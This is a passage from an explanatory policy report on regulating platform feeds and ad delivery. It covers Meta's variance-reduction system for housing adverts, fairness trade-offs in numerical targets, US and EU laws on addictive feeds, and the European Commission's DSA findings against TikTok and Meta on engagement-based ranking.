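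Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to US job and credit adverts in October 2023, but without the settlement's targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result with no VRS. They tested only one advert on three audiences, so this isn't strong evidence about job adverts in general. But one would expect this result if Meta tuned the system to the targets a court could enforce.

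### Who counts, and how often

Ebadolahi (2025) turned these findings into a list of minimum standards in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for Upturn, an American non-profit that works on technology and justice. The first standard is to count people rather than impressions, because under the settlement's formula an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gap.

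Under the settlement, an advert with 1,001 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of the larger adverts outside the 10% limit for race, and it could choose those with the most impressions.

Imana and colleagues worked out what that could mean from a sample of nearly 33,000 American political adverts, which they assume have roughly the same size distribution as housing adverts. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has exploited this. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for small and large adverts and having the reviewer check which adverts miss the limits.

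Ebadolahi would also rule out levelling down, minimise any extra cost to advertisers, and give independent auditors enough data to test the system. She thinks a baseline should not depend on how Meta delivered adverts in the past, as the 30-day weighting does.

### After June 2026

The court's order bound Meta only until 27 June 2026. When the Justice Department announced the targets in 2023, it said court oversight and regular review would end on that date (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*). In July 2026, Meta's public page about the VRS had no entry about the expiry and did not state whether the system would stay in place.

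The public record had become sparse well before then. In December 2023 Meta promised to post the reviewer's reports on its page as they appeared, but that was the page's last update. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the latest covering the summer of 2024. A statute would have avoided a fixed end date, but a settlement was quicker to obtain and let engineers help write the measure.

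### The Dutch and French rulings

Equality bodies in Europe have examined how Meta delivers job adverts under general discrimination law, without a numerical limit. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. In October 2025 France's Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated indirectly by sex. Campaigners brought both complaints, using test adverts from the investigative group Global Witness.

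Neither body can fine Meta, and neither specified how large a gap would be acceptable. Such a finding can cover any advert with a clearly skewed audience, including the large ones that the American targets might miss. But a company that wants to comply has to guess how much change is enough, and a regulator checking a year later would have no agreed measure of progress. Meta's 2023 announcements of the VRS covered the United States and Canada, not Europe.

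### Which kind of fairness?

To set a numerical target, a regulator has to decide what should be equal, and making one thing equal can make another less equal. In a hypothetical example, an employer advertises an engineering job to an audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 300 men and 100 women would want to apply. The budget covers showing the ad once each to 400 people, and the system can identify exactly who would want to apply.

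| Rule | Men reached | Women reached | Interested men who see the advert | Interested women who see the advert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for men and women | 200 | 200 | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Gap of at most 10% | 240 | 160 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Reach everyone interested | 300 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

With a budget for 400 people, the employer can't have equal shares and reach all 300 interested men. Equal shares mean that 100 interested men miss the advert while 100 uninterested women see it. Reaching everyone interested leaves a gap of 25%, far over the settlement's limit. Better predictions wouldn't help, because the example already assumes perfect ones. Equal shares could still give interested men and women the same chance of seeing the advert, 67%, but only if 33 interested women missed it too, which is levelling down. The conflict would disappear if the employer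 could pay to reach 600 people, or if men and women were equally interested.

The choice between showing an advert to equal shares of each group and letting it follow interest depends partly on why the groups' interests differ. Meta gives the example of women who express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models. A system that follows interest would show them fewer physics jobs and help to preserve the difference. Equal shares would interrupt that process, with some disadvantage to the employer and to the men who miss the advert. The case for equal shares is strong for housing, because decades of segregation have shaped where people look for a home. It is weaker for products such as golf clubs, where missing an advert does a person very little harm.

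Ebadolahi wants adverts to reach groups equitably, and she wants platforms to act on users' stated preferences instead of predicting what users will find relevant. If men and women state different preferences, a platform can't fully meet both standards.

Another common idea of fairness is to ignore sex and race altogether. The 2019 settlement moved in that direction by removing sensitive data, but the skew remained. The VRS, by contrast, has to estimate people's race to measure whether the outcome is equal. A regulator that banned all use of such data would protect privacy but prevent anyone from calculating the gap.

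Whoever sets the target also has to choose which groups to compare. The settlement measures sex and race separately, and covers neither disability nor religion, although the Fair Housing Act protects both. If an eligible audience had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, an advert could be shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The people who saw it would be half female and half Black, so neither measure would show a gap, even though no Black woman had seen the advert.

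Measuring sex and race together would expose that, but it would divide each audience into eight groups instead of two or four. An advert with 300 impressions would then have fewer than 40 per group on average, and the noise that Meta adds for privacy could hide a real gap or create a false one. A regulator could raise the minimum number of impressions an advert needs before it is measured, but that would leave more small landlords outside the rule. It could instead combine the results of many adverts, but the combined results would not show what happened with any single advert.

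## How do laws define an addictive feed, and what do they require instead?

Legislators have tried to define the kind of feed that causes compulsive use because they have no baseline for measuring the use itself. The audience that sees a housing advert can be compared with the eligible audience, but nobody has agreed how long a teenager should spend scrolling. New York and California define an addictive feed by its use of personal data. The European Union's proposals combine a list of features, such as endless scrolling, with a test of whether a design is likely to cause compulsive use.

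Few of these rules are in force. California's law, SB 976, took effect in January 2025, though court challenges have delayed parts of it. The European Commission's guidelines on minors date from July 2025 but aren't binding. New York passed its SAFE for Kids Act in 2024, but the ban on addictive feeds doesn't start until 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The EU KIDS Act, the Digital Fairness Act and Australia's Digital Duty of Care Bill are still proposals.

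| Instrument | Main target | Whom it protects | Default feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Personalisation | Under-18s | Not personalised, unless a parent consents |
| California, SB 976 | Personalisation | Under-18s | Not personalised, unless a parent consents |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Signals and features | Under-18s | Personalised, mainly from stated preferences |
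| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Features, signals and likely effect | Under-18s, and anyone not shown to be an adult | Personalised from stated preferences, with breaks |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Features and likely effect | All consumers | Unchanged, with an off switch for addictive features |

### New York and California: feeds that use personal data

The New York and California laws apply only to media that users post or share, so they don't cover Netflix's recommendations. New York defines a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks several such items using "information associated with the user or the user's device". California's definition also covers information "provided by the user". Neither definition depends on how long people use the feed or how they feel afterwards.

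The exceptions allow posts from accounts the user follows, search results, private messages and the next item in a series by the same creator. A minor whose parents haven't consented would therefore mostly see posts from followed accounts, usually in chronological order. In California, even a minor with consent gets only an hour a day of the personalised feed unless a parent changes the setting. Both laws also restrict notifications at night.

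These laws ban the use of personal data because it lets a platform learn what holds each child's attention. Under such a ban, the state doesn't have to judge individual posts or prove that a particular feed harmed anyone. The ban would probably also reduce platform use, as chronological feeds did in the 2020 election experiment.

The definition leaves out some feeds designed to hold attention. For example, a platform could rank every video by its average viewing time across all users and show everyone the same list. That feed would not meet the statutory definition of addictive, because it would use no information about the person watching.

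The definition also covers personalisation that might help. The teenager whose feed is full of weight-loss videos can ask the platform to block a particular account. But a system that learned from her "not interested" presses to avoid similar videos would be using her earlier interactions, so it would need her parents' consent, just like a system that used her viewing time to find more of them.

The number of minors who stay on the default feed depends on how many parents consent. Few parents use the controls that platforms already offer. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 200,000 parents used its parental controls, or one parent for every hundred teenagers. If consent were as rare, nearly all minors would keep the non-personalised feed. But platforms would have a much stronger reason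 to ask parents for consent than they had to promote parental controls.

### The Commission's 2025 guidelines: signals and settings

The DSA requires platforms open to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security, but it does not mention addictive design by name, as Tech Policy Press' *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* points out. The Commission's guidelines fill in some of the detail. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, they run to more than 60 pages and cover topics from private accounts to recommender systems.

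Unlike the American laws, the guidelines allow personalised feeds for minors. They advise platforms to rely mainly on explicit signals and to turn off, by default, features that encourage excessive use. These include autoplay, push notifications and "streaks", which count the consecutive days two users have been in touch and reset to zero if they miss one. Minors can turn these features back on.

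A platform can ignore the guidelines if it protects minors well enough by other means, so the Commission would have to show that those other means were inadequate. The European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate the guidelines during 2026. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* concludes that authorities would have to assess addictive designs case by case against that high threshold.

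### The KIDS Act: features and stated preferences

The European Commission published its proposal for the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). It would make some of the guidelines binding law, as Schmon (2026) notes in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states before it can take effect.

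Article 9 would ban social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists the article's examples: autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and penalties for staying away. Because either intent or likelihood would be enough, a regulator could rely on a company's internal plans before there was evidence of an effect, or act against a design whose harmful effect the company hadn't planned.

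Separate rules cover ranking. *The Platform, Singular* (Hof, 2026) quotes a requirement to give "priority and primary weight to explicit user-stated preferences", and reports that platforms would have to turn off engagement-based suggestions by default. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rule more strictly, as a duty to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. The wording quoted in the first source may still let platforms give those signals some weight, as long as explicit preferences have "primary weight".

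A company could give stated preferences the largest weight and still let viewing time determine the order. For example, it could give a weight of 20 to the probability that a user presses "show me more" and 1 to the probability that they watch to the end.

| Video | "Show me more" | Watch to the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Street fight | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84 |

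The fight ranks first, even though the user is five times as likely to ask for more guitar lessons as for more fights. People rarely press "show me more", so its weight would have to exceed 62.5 to reverse the order. A regulator would do better to define "primary weight" by how much stated preferences change the order of the feed than by the size of the weight in the formula.

### Why the KIDS Act regulates design, and whom it covers

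The Commission has a legal reason for regulating design instead of content. Dreyer's German commentary, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, explains that judging media content for young people has traditionally been a matter for the member states. Notifications, default settings and recommender systems work in much the same way whatever content they carry, so the Commission can rely on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market to regulate them. It also wants to replace diverging national rules with a single set.

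The proposal would limit accounts as well as feeds. Dreyer explains that children would need to be 15 to open their own account on a service with risky features, such as a recommender that profiles users or a design that encourages heavy use. Parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, limited to an hour a day, and could shorten that limit but not extend it. They could also allow younger children protected access to some video services, with recommendations and search turned off.

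Because the age limit applies only to services with certain features, platforms have an incentive to offer a service without them. In theory, a social network with no profiling, no recommendations from strangers and none of the other listed features could accept younger users. Dreyer notes that every platform with a large audience currently has at least one of these features.

The rules on feeds would affect many adults too. Galissaire reports that the design duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. An adult who declined an age check would therefore get the feed meant for minors. Schmon argues that this will expand intrusive age verification and undermine everyone's privacy. The American laws create a similar problem, since a platform must be able to tell adults from minors to treat them differently.

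Hof also objects that small providers would not be exempt. The Commission believes they can harm minors as much as large ones can. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, already avoids most of the features in Article 9. But a volunteer who runs a server for 100 people would have the same duties as Instagram, including age checks that Mastodon servers can't currently perform. The Commission concedes that it can't estimate the cost to small providers. The proposal might therefore penalise some services whose feeds already work the way the Commission wants.

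The Commission's impact analysis does little to settle these doubts. Marsh (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, found unresolved strikethrough text and an unfinished list of health benefits in the published version. Marsh also argues that the analysis states benefits confidently but hedges the costs, and that it uses survey results selectively. For example, the Commission cites a poll as support for age limits, but the teenagers polled preferred better enforcement of existing rules, by 48% to 45%. Marsh quotes the legal scholar Michael Veale, who calls the drafting "little short of chaotic" and wants the Commission to withdraw the proposal.

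Most of Marsh's examples concern the age limit, so they are weaker evidence against the rules on feeds. Still, a rushed analysis is a poor basis for choosing between, say, a ban on endless scrolling and a rule about signals. If the choice proves wrong, it may not be corrected until a review planned for 2030.

### The Digital Fairness Act: an off switch for adults

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend protection to adults. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects people from practices that distort such decisions, so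 a company that manipulates someone into watching another hour of videos could break the law even if that person buys nothing.

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI as examples. Companies could keep these features on, but would have to let users turn them off. The Commission could update the article through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself under powers in the main law.

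Those examples don't include personalised ranking, although a 2023 European Parliament resolution included personalised recommendations in a similar list. If Article 17 doesn't cover ranking, adults could use it to turn off autoplay but not to change how the platform chooses videos. The DSA's right to a feed without profiling applies only to the largest platforms.

The Commission considered a stricter rule that would have kept attention-maximising features off for everyone unless they turned them on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this option partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The concern about consumers' experience has some force, because many adults like autoplay when they are watching a series or listening to music. They may be annoyed by a default that suits people with an overuse problem.

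Digital-rights groups wanted the stricter rule. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of such groups, recommends turning off features that encourage people to spend time or money. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, fears that companies will make the settings tiresome and the public will blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. She points out that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted users to opt in. These people had chosen to respond and already favoured action, so the figure does not show what most Europeans want.

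The proposal would offer some protection against a repeat of the cookie banners by banning deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Sibony and colleagues also list a ban on designs that undermine compliance. A company presumably couldn't hide the switch deep in a menu or ask users every day to turn autoplay back on. These bans wouldn't help people who never look for the switch.

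### How many people use an off switch?

Most of the evidence suggests that few people would. People made little use of ranking controls, both at the platforms in the 2024 workshop and on the Chinese apps that tried to broaden narrow feeds. X's chronological feed was more popular, and about a quarter of participants in the 2023 experiment already used it. But it was a tab at the top of the screen, which is easier to find than a setting.

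Suppose turning off autoplay and endless scrolling saves a person 20 minutes a day. If the features are on by default and 3% of users turn them off, the average saving across all users is 0.6 minutes (0.03 × 20). If they are off by default and 3% of users turn them on, the average saving is 19.4 minutes (0.97 × 20). The real gap would be smaller, because people have more reason to turn on a feature they enjoy than to find out how to turn it off. But even if half of all users turned the features back on, the average saving would be 10 minutes.

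An average may understate the value of the switch, since the few people who use it could be those who most need it. The voluntary screen-time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiments reduced use. But the researchers showed people the limits and asked them to choose, so the result is better evidence for a prominent choice than for a setting that users have to find.

A protective default can also fail if it is easy to override. TikTok tested a 60-minute daily limit that teenagers could override by entering a passcode. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in October 2024, average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The KIDS Act's one-hour limit for 13- and 14-year-olds would be much stricter, because even their parents couldn't extend it.

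### What counts as compulsive or excessive?

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Critics doubt the term can work as a legal category. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls it "made-up" and says social media addiction is not a recognised disorder that a doctor can diagnose. It also argues a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to any engaging medium, including books and television.

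A law can address a consumer problem without a medical diagnosis, and there is good evidence that many people use social media more than they want to. But ITIF is right that time alone is a poor test. Suppose autoplay and better search each add 20 minutes to the average user's day, and users later say they are glad of only 4 of the minutes autoplay added but 18 of those search added. Engagement rises equally, but autoplay adds 16 minutes of unwanted use and search adds 2. A regulator could apply the word "excessive" much more predictably if it meant unwanted use, though it would need surveys or experiments to measure it.

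Laws can also ban particular designs, which avoids arguments about their effects. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, sees the Digital Fairness Act as an opportunity to blacklist some manipulative and addictive practices. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* reports a similar demand for minors. MEPs want to ban the most harmful practices and have other addictive features, such as infinite scrolling, turned off by default.

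A list of banned features is easier for companies to follow, but designers can replace a banned feature with a slightly different one. The KIDS Act pairs its examples with a general test partly for this reason. A new design that isn't on the list could still break the rule if it was likely to cause compulsive use.

Australia has chosen a more general approach. Its government announced in November 2024 that it would create a duty for platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and it released the draft Digital Duty of Care Bill in September 2026. A duty of that kind doesn't define an addictive feed, so it can cover new designs without an amendment, but a company would have to work out for itself whether endless scrolling is a foreseeable cause of harm to its users and which steps are reasonable.

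### Three feeds under each definition

Applying the rules to three feeds for a 16-year-old makes the differences clearer. The first shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, but scrolls endlessly. The second chooses posts based on viewing history and stops after 20. The third ranks posts by how the user would probably answer "Was this worth your time?"

| Rule | Chronological, endless scroll | Personalised, ends after 20 posts | Ranked by survey answers |
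|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California | Allowed | Needs a parent's consent | Needs consent if based on the user's own answers or behaviour |
| Commission guidelines | Scrolling discouraged | Reliance on viewing history discouraged | Closest to the advice |
| KIDS Act | Probably banned without breaks | Probably barred as a default | Depends on the data behind the predictions |
| Digital Fairness Act | Needs an off switch for scrolling | Probably not covered by Article 17 | Probably not covered, unless it scrolls endlessly |

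A chronological feed passes the American test but probably fails the KIDS Act's, so a ban on personalisation and a ban on features can't substitute for each other. Under the American laws, a teenager who follows 2,000 accounts would still have more posts than she could finish in a day. The KIDS Act would interrupt her scrolling but wouldn't restrict the order of the posts.

If a feed stops after 20 posts but one tap loads another 20, someone who looks at 200 posts has to tap only nine times. Those taps may be enough of a pause for a person who has lost track of time, or they may become automatic within a week. A "meaningful" break would have to be more than a button, and a regulator could reasonably ask the company to run an experiment comparing different kinds of break.

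The two approaches differ most in how they treat a feed ranked by users' survey answers. Such a feed resembles the default that "Better Feeds" proposes for minors, and it fits the Commission's preference for explicit signals. In California, however, a survey answer is information "provided by the user", so a feed based on it is addictive by definition. An exception for deliberately stated preferences would fix this, but it would give companies an incentive to label all sorts of behaviour as stated preferences.

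Even in Europe, it is unclear whether the survey-ranked feed complies. The platform has to predict most survey answers, usually from viewing history and other implicit signals. If the KIDS Act excluded those signals, the platform could use only the teenager's own answers and general information about each post, so its predictions would be worse. If the Act required only that stated preferences have "primary weight", the platform could argue that a predicted survey answer is a stated preference, even for a teenager who has never filled in a survey.

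A chronological feed of followed accounts, with real stopping points, would probably satisfy all of these rules. It would also be much less useful to teenagers who follow few accounts or want to discover new ones, and it might show them more content from untrustworthy sources, as chronological feeds did in the 2020 experiment.

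## What has the European Union told platforms to change in their ranking?

In November 2026, the European Commission told TikTok in preliminary findings that it should stop using viewing time to recommend videos. The Commission relied on a general duty to reduce risks in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which doesn't name any signal that platforms must leave out when ranking posts. The Commission will rely on the DSA until the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act become law. By early December 2026, it had not issued a final decision or accepted a commitment that would change how a platform ranks posts or videos.

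### The duties that affect ranking

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions (*Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, Prighter's online copy of that part of the law). These include the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees. Platforms must also describe any options for changing the parameters. A platform that ranked videos purely by predicted viewing time could comply by stating that in its terms.

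Three further articles apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of the recommender that doesn't use profiling, but they can keep the personalised feed as the default.

Articles 34 and 35 also apply to the default feed. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how the design of its recommender affects them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as "testing and adapting" recommender systems. A recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman adds that platforms may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations", but the law doesn't specify which criteria.

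### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission often starts by asking a company for information. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and collects more evidence. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes one part of the TikTok case. Investigators studied the company's risk assessments, internal data and answers to several requests for information, reviewed scientific research, and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

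If the Commission still believes the company broke the law, it sends preliminary findings. The company can then examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The company may also offer commitments, which become legally binding if the Commission accepts them. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but according to Tech Policy Press it reportedly hoped to bring in up to $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion.

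A recent case against Meta shows how commitments work. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings about how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made the changes Meta had proposed binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a reporting form works, but a commitment about ranking would also need an agreed way to show that the feed had changed.

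### TikTok's first two sets of findings in 2026

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they cover subjects including addictive design, the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system and minors who misrepresent their age. The first findings on the design of the feed came almost two years later.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system". It argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. It said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how often people open the app and how much time minors spend on it at night. It also said the screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and the parental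 controls required time and skill from parents.

The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender, but didn't specify in its published summary what the adapted recommender should do. TikTok told Tech Policy Press that the Commission's findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describe the case as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture rather than at illegal content, data protection or competition.

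The findings of 24 July concerned minors' accounts. In *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*, McNeil (2026) reports for the Associated Press that users aged 13 to 15 could easily make their accounts public. The European Commission also objected that TikTok could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user through the "For You" feed. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' content there, which would constrain its ranking. TikTok replied that it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively with the Commission".

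### Rabbit holes

On 6 November the European Commission addressed how TikTok ranks videos. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more similar content the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful, especially for minors and vulnerable adults, when the videos concern topics such as sadness, isolation or body image.

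Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that they deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said that videos such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" could look harmless on their own but do damage through repetition. They stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove anything. Few people would object to a feed full of guitar lessons, so officials still have to decide which subjects are harmful in large amounts.

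Amnesty International had already raised similar concerns. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty research in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This is good evidence that the feed can narrow quickly, but it doesn't show how many children's feeds do so or how much worse those children feel as a result.

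The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm might lead people into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them did not work well enough. TikTok's attempts to diversify recommendations left too much similar content in the feed. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission says this is because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's "choice to see less of certain content", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

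Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform and, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. They distinguished it from cases about notifications or endless scrolling, and one said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

The worldwide claim is true only in a narrow sense. The US Justice Department had already made Meta change how it delivers housing adverts, though that case concerned discrimination. China's 2024 campaign against "information cocoons" was based on almost the same complaint as the Commission's case. The Commission's case is unusual because it challenges the ranking of ordinary videos by engagement, and does so under a law that gives the company a formal right of reply.

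TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform is built and its commitment to safety. It said it had a strong record of protecting users and gave them "direct and intuitive control". Its detailed answer should come in its written reply. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to judge the dispute, partly because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them.

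### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

The press release gives four examples of changes TikTok needs to make "at this stage of the investigation". *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), from the Associated Press, describes the first three similarly, and the wire report *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) also mentions the fourth.

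| Change | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| Rely more on users' explicit preferences | How much more, and whether a predicted survey answer counts |
| Disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending content | Whether TikTok could still predict viewing time from other data, or use it to judge new versions of the feed |
| Make user controls easier to find and use | How strongly a control must affect later recommendations |
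| Test the algorithm regularly | What to measure, and what result would be good enough |

An example with invented numbers shows why the second change could make "not interested" work better. Suppose TikTok scores each video by adding the probability that a user watches it to the end and twice the probability that they like it, then subtracting three times the probability that they press "not interested". Two teenagers tend to watch weight-loss videos to the end, but only the first keeps pressing "not interested".

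| Video | Watch to the end | Like | "Not interested" | Score | Score without viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video, first teenager | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Weight-loss video, second teenager | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Dance video, either teenager | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With viewing time in the formula, the weight-loss video ranks above the dance video for both teenagers, even though the first teenager has repeatedly asked to see less weight-loss content. Without viewing time, the first teenager gets the dance video. The second still gets the weight-loss video, because she is slightly more likely to like it and hasn't objected to it.

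The change would therefore most help people who want to leave a rabbit hole and say so. To protect a teenager who likes every weight-loss video she sees, TikTok would need to limit repetition directly. The Commission says TikTok's existing attempts to do this are inadequate, but the examples the Commission has published don't include a maximum number of similar videos.

Removing viewing time could also make the feed worse for people who rarely like or comment on anything. Regular testing could show how serious this problem is if TikTok compares users of the two feeds and measures satisfaction as well as repetition.

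### TikTok's own risk assessment

TikTok had acknowledged some of these risks itself. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the assessment that the company published under the DSA in 2025. TikTok calls repeated videos on one theme "Concentrated Content". It accepts that recommending videos based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video follows the rules.

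But TikTok doesn't rate this risk separately. It puts Concentrated Content in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It gives the whole category one set of ratings: medium-high severity, likely to occur, and medium risk after TikTok's safety measures. Readers can't tell whether TikTok considers rabbit holes more or less serious than the other problems, or how the risk differs between children and adults. Isola also found little information about what TikTok shows people after a first video on a sensitive subject, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

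TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, uses models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated. TikTok doesn't state in the assessment how much repetition it allows. It says it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", so the limit can change without anyone outside the company knowing.

A more basic flaw in the evidence for the final rating is that TikTok partly relies on figures for videos it removed under its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removing more banned videos doesn't show that anyone saw fewer of the permitted ones in a row.

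TikTok's evidence about the tools it gives users is no better. Isola finds that TikTok measures how many people adopt the tools, not what effect they have. A popular tool can have very little effect. Suppose 3 million people refresh their feeds and each then sees one fewer weight-loss video a week, while 200,000 people use a filter that removes 30 a week. Refreshing has 15 times as many users, but it prevents 3 million views a week and the filter prevents 6 million. To measure each tool's effect, TikTok would have to compare what people saw after using it with what similar people saw without it.

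TikTok may already have had the means to test dispersion this way. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the death of a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that TikTok had put him in a control group of about 10% of users, who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users would have given TikTok much better evidence than adoption figures about whether the changes reduced repetition. The review's finding doesn't prove that the feed caused his death, and withholding a safety feature from so many people raises ethical questions.

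### The findings against Meta

In July 2026, after a two-year investigation, the Commission issued similar findings on addictive design against Facebook and Instagram. Pandey, in *EU Asks Meta To Alter Addictive Features On Instagram, Facebook*, reports that the Commission accused Meta of failing to properly assess the risks of autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender systems less focused on increasing engagement.

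The last request comes closer to prescribing a ranking objective than anything in the November findings against TikTok, but it is vaguer. A regulator could check whether viewing time still affects TikTok's recommendations, but Meta could meet a demand for "less" focus on engagement by slightly reducing a few ranking weights.

Meta disagreed with the findings and said they didn't accurately reflect the steps it had taken to protect teenagers. Its spokesman, Ben Walters, pointed to Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced after the investigation began and which let parents block Instagram at night and limit daily use to as little as 15 minutes. These controls could help families that use them, but they don't address the complaint about ranking. The Commission had also already objected that Meta's parental controls took considerable time and technical skill to use.

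Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Meta would either change its design or face a non-compliance decision. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

### Has a duty to reduce risk become a rule about the objective?

For TikTok, the duty is starting to work like a restriction on inputs. The Commission has named a signal it wants the company to drop, and it can threaten a large fine. Isola argues that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds, which must assess whether a first viewing leads to a series of harmful recommendations and whether their safeguards interrupt it. Officials told reporters they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok". A company that ranks by viewing time now has good reason to look for alternatives before the Commission investigates it.

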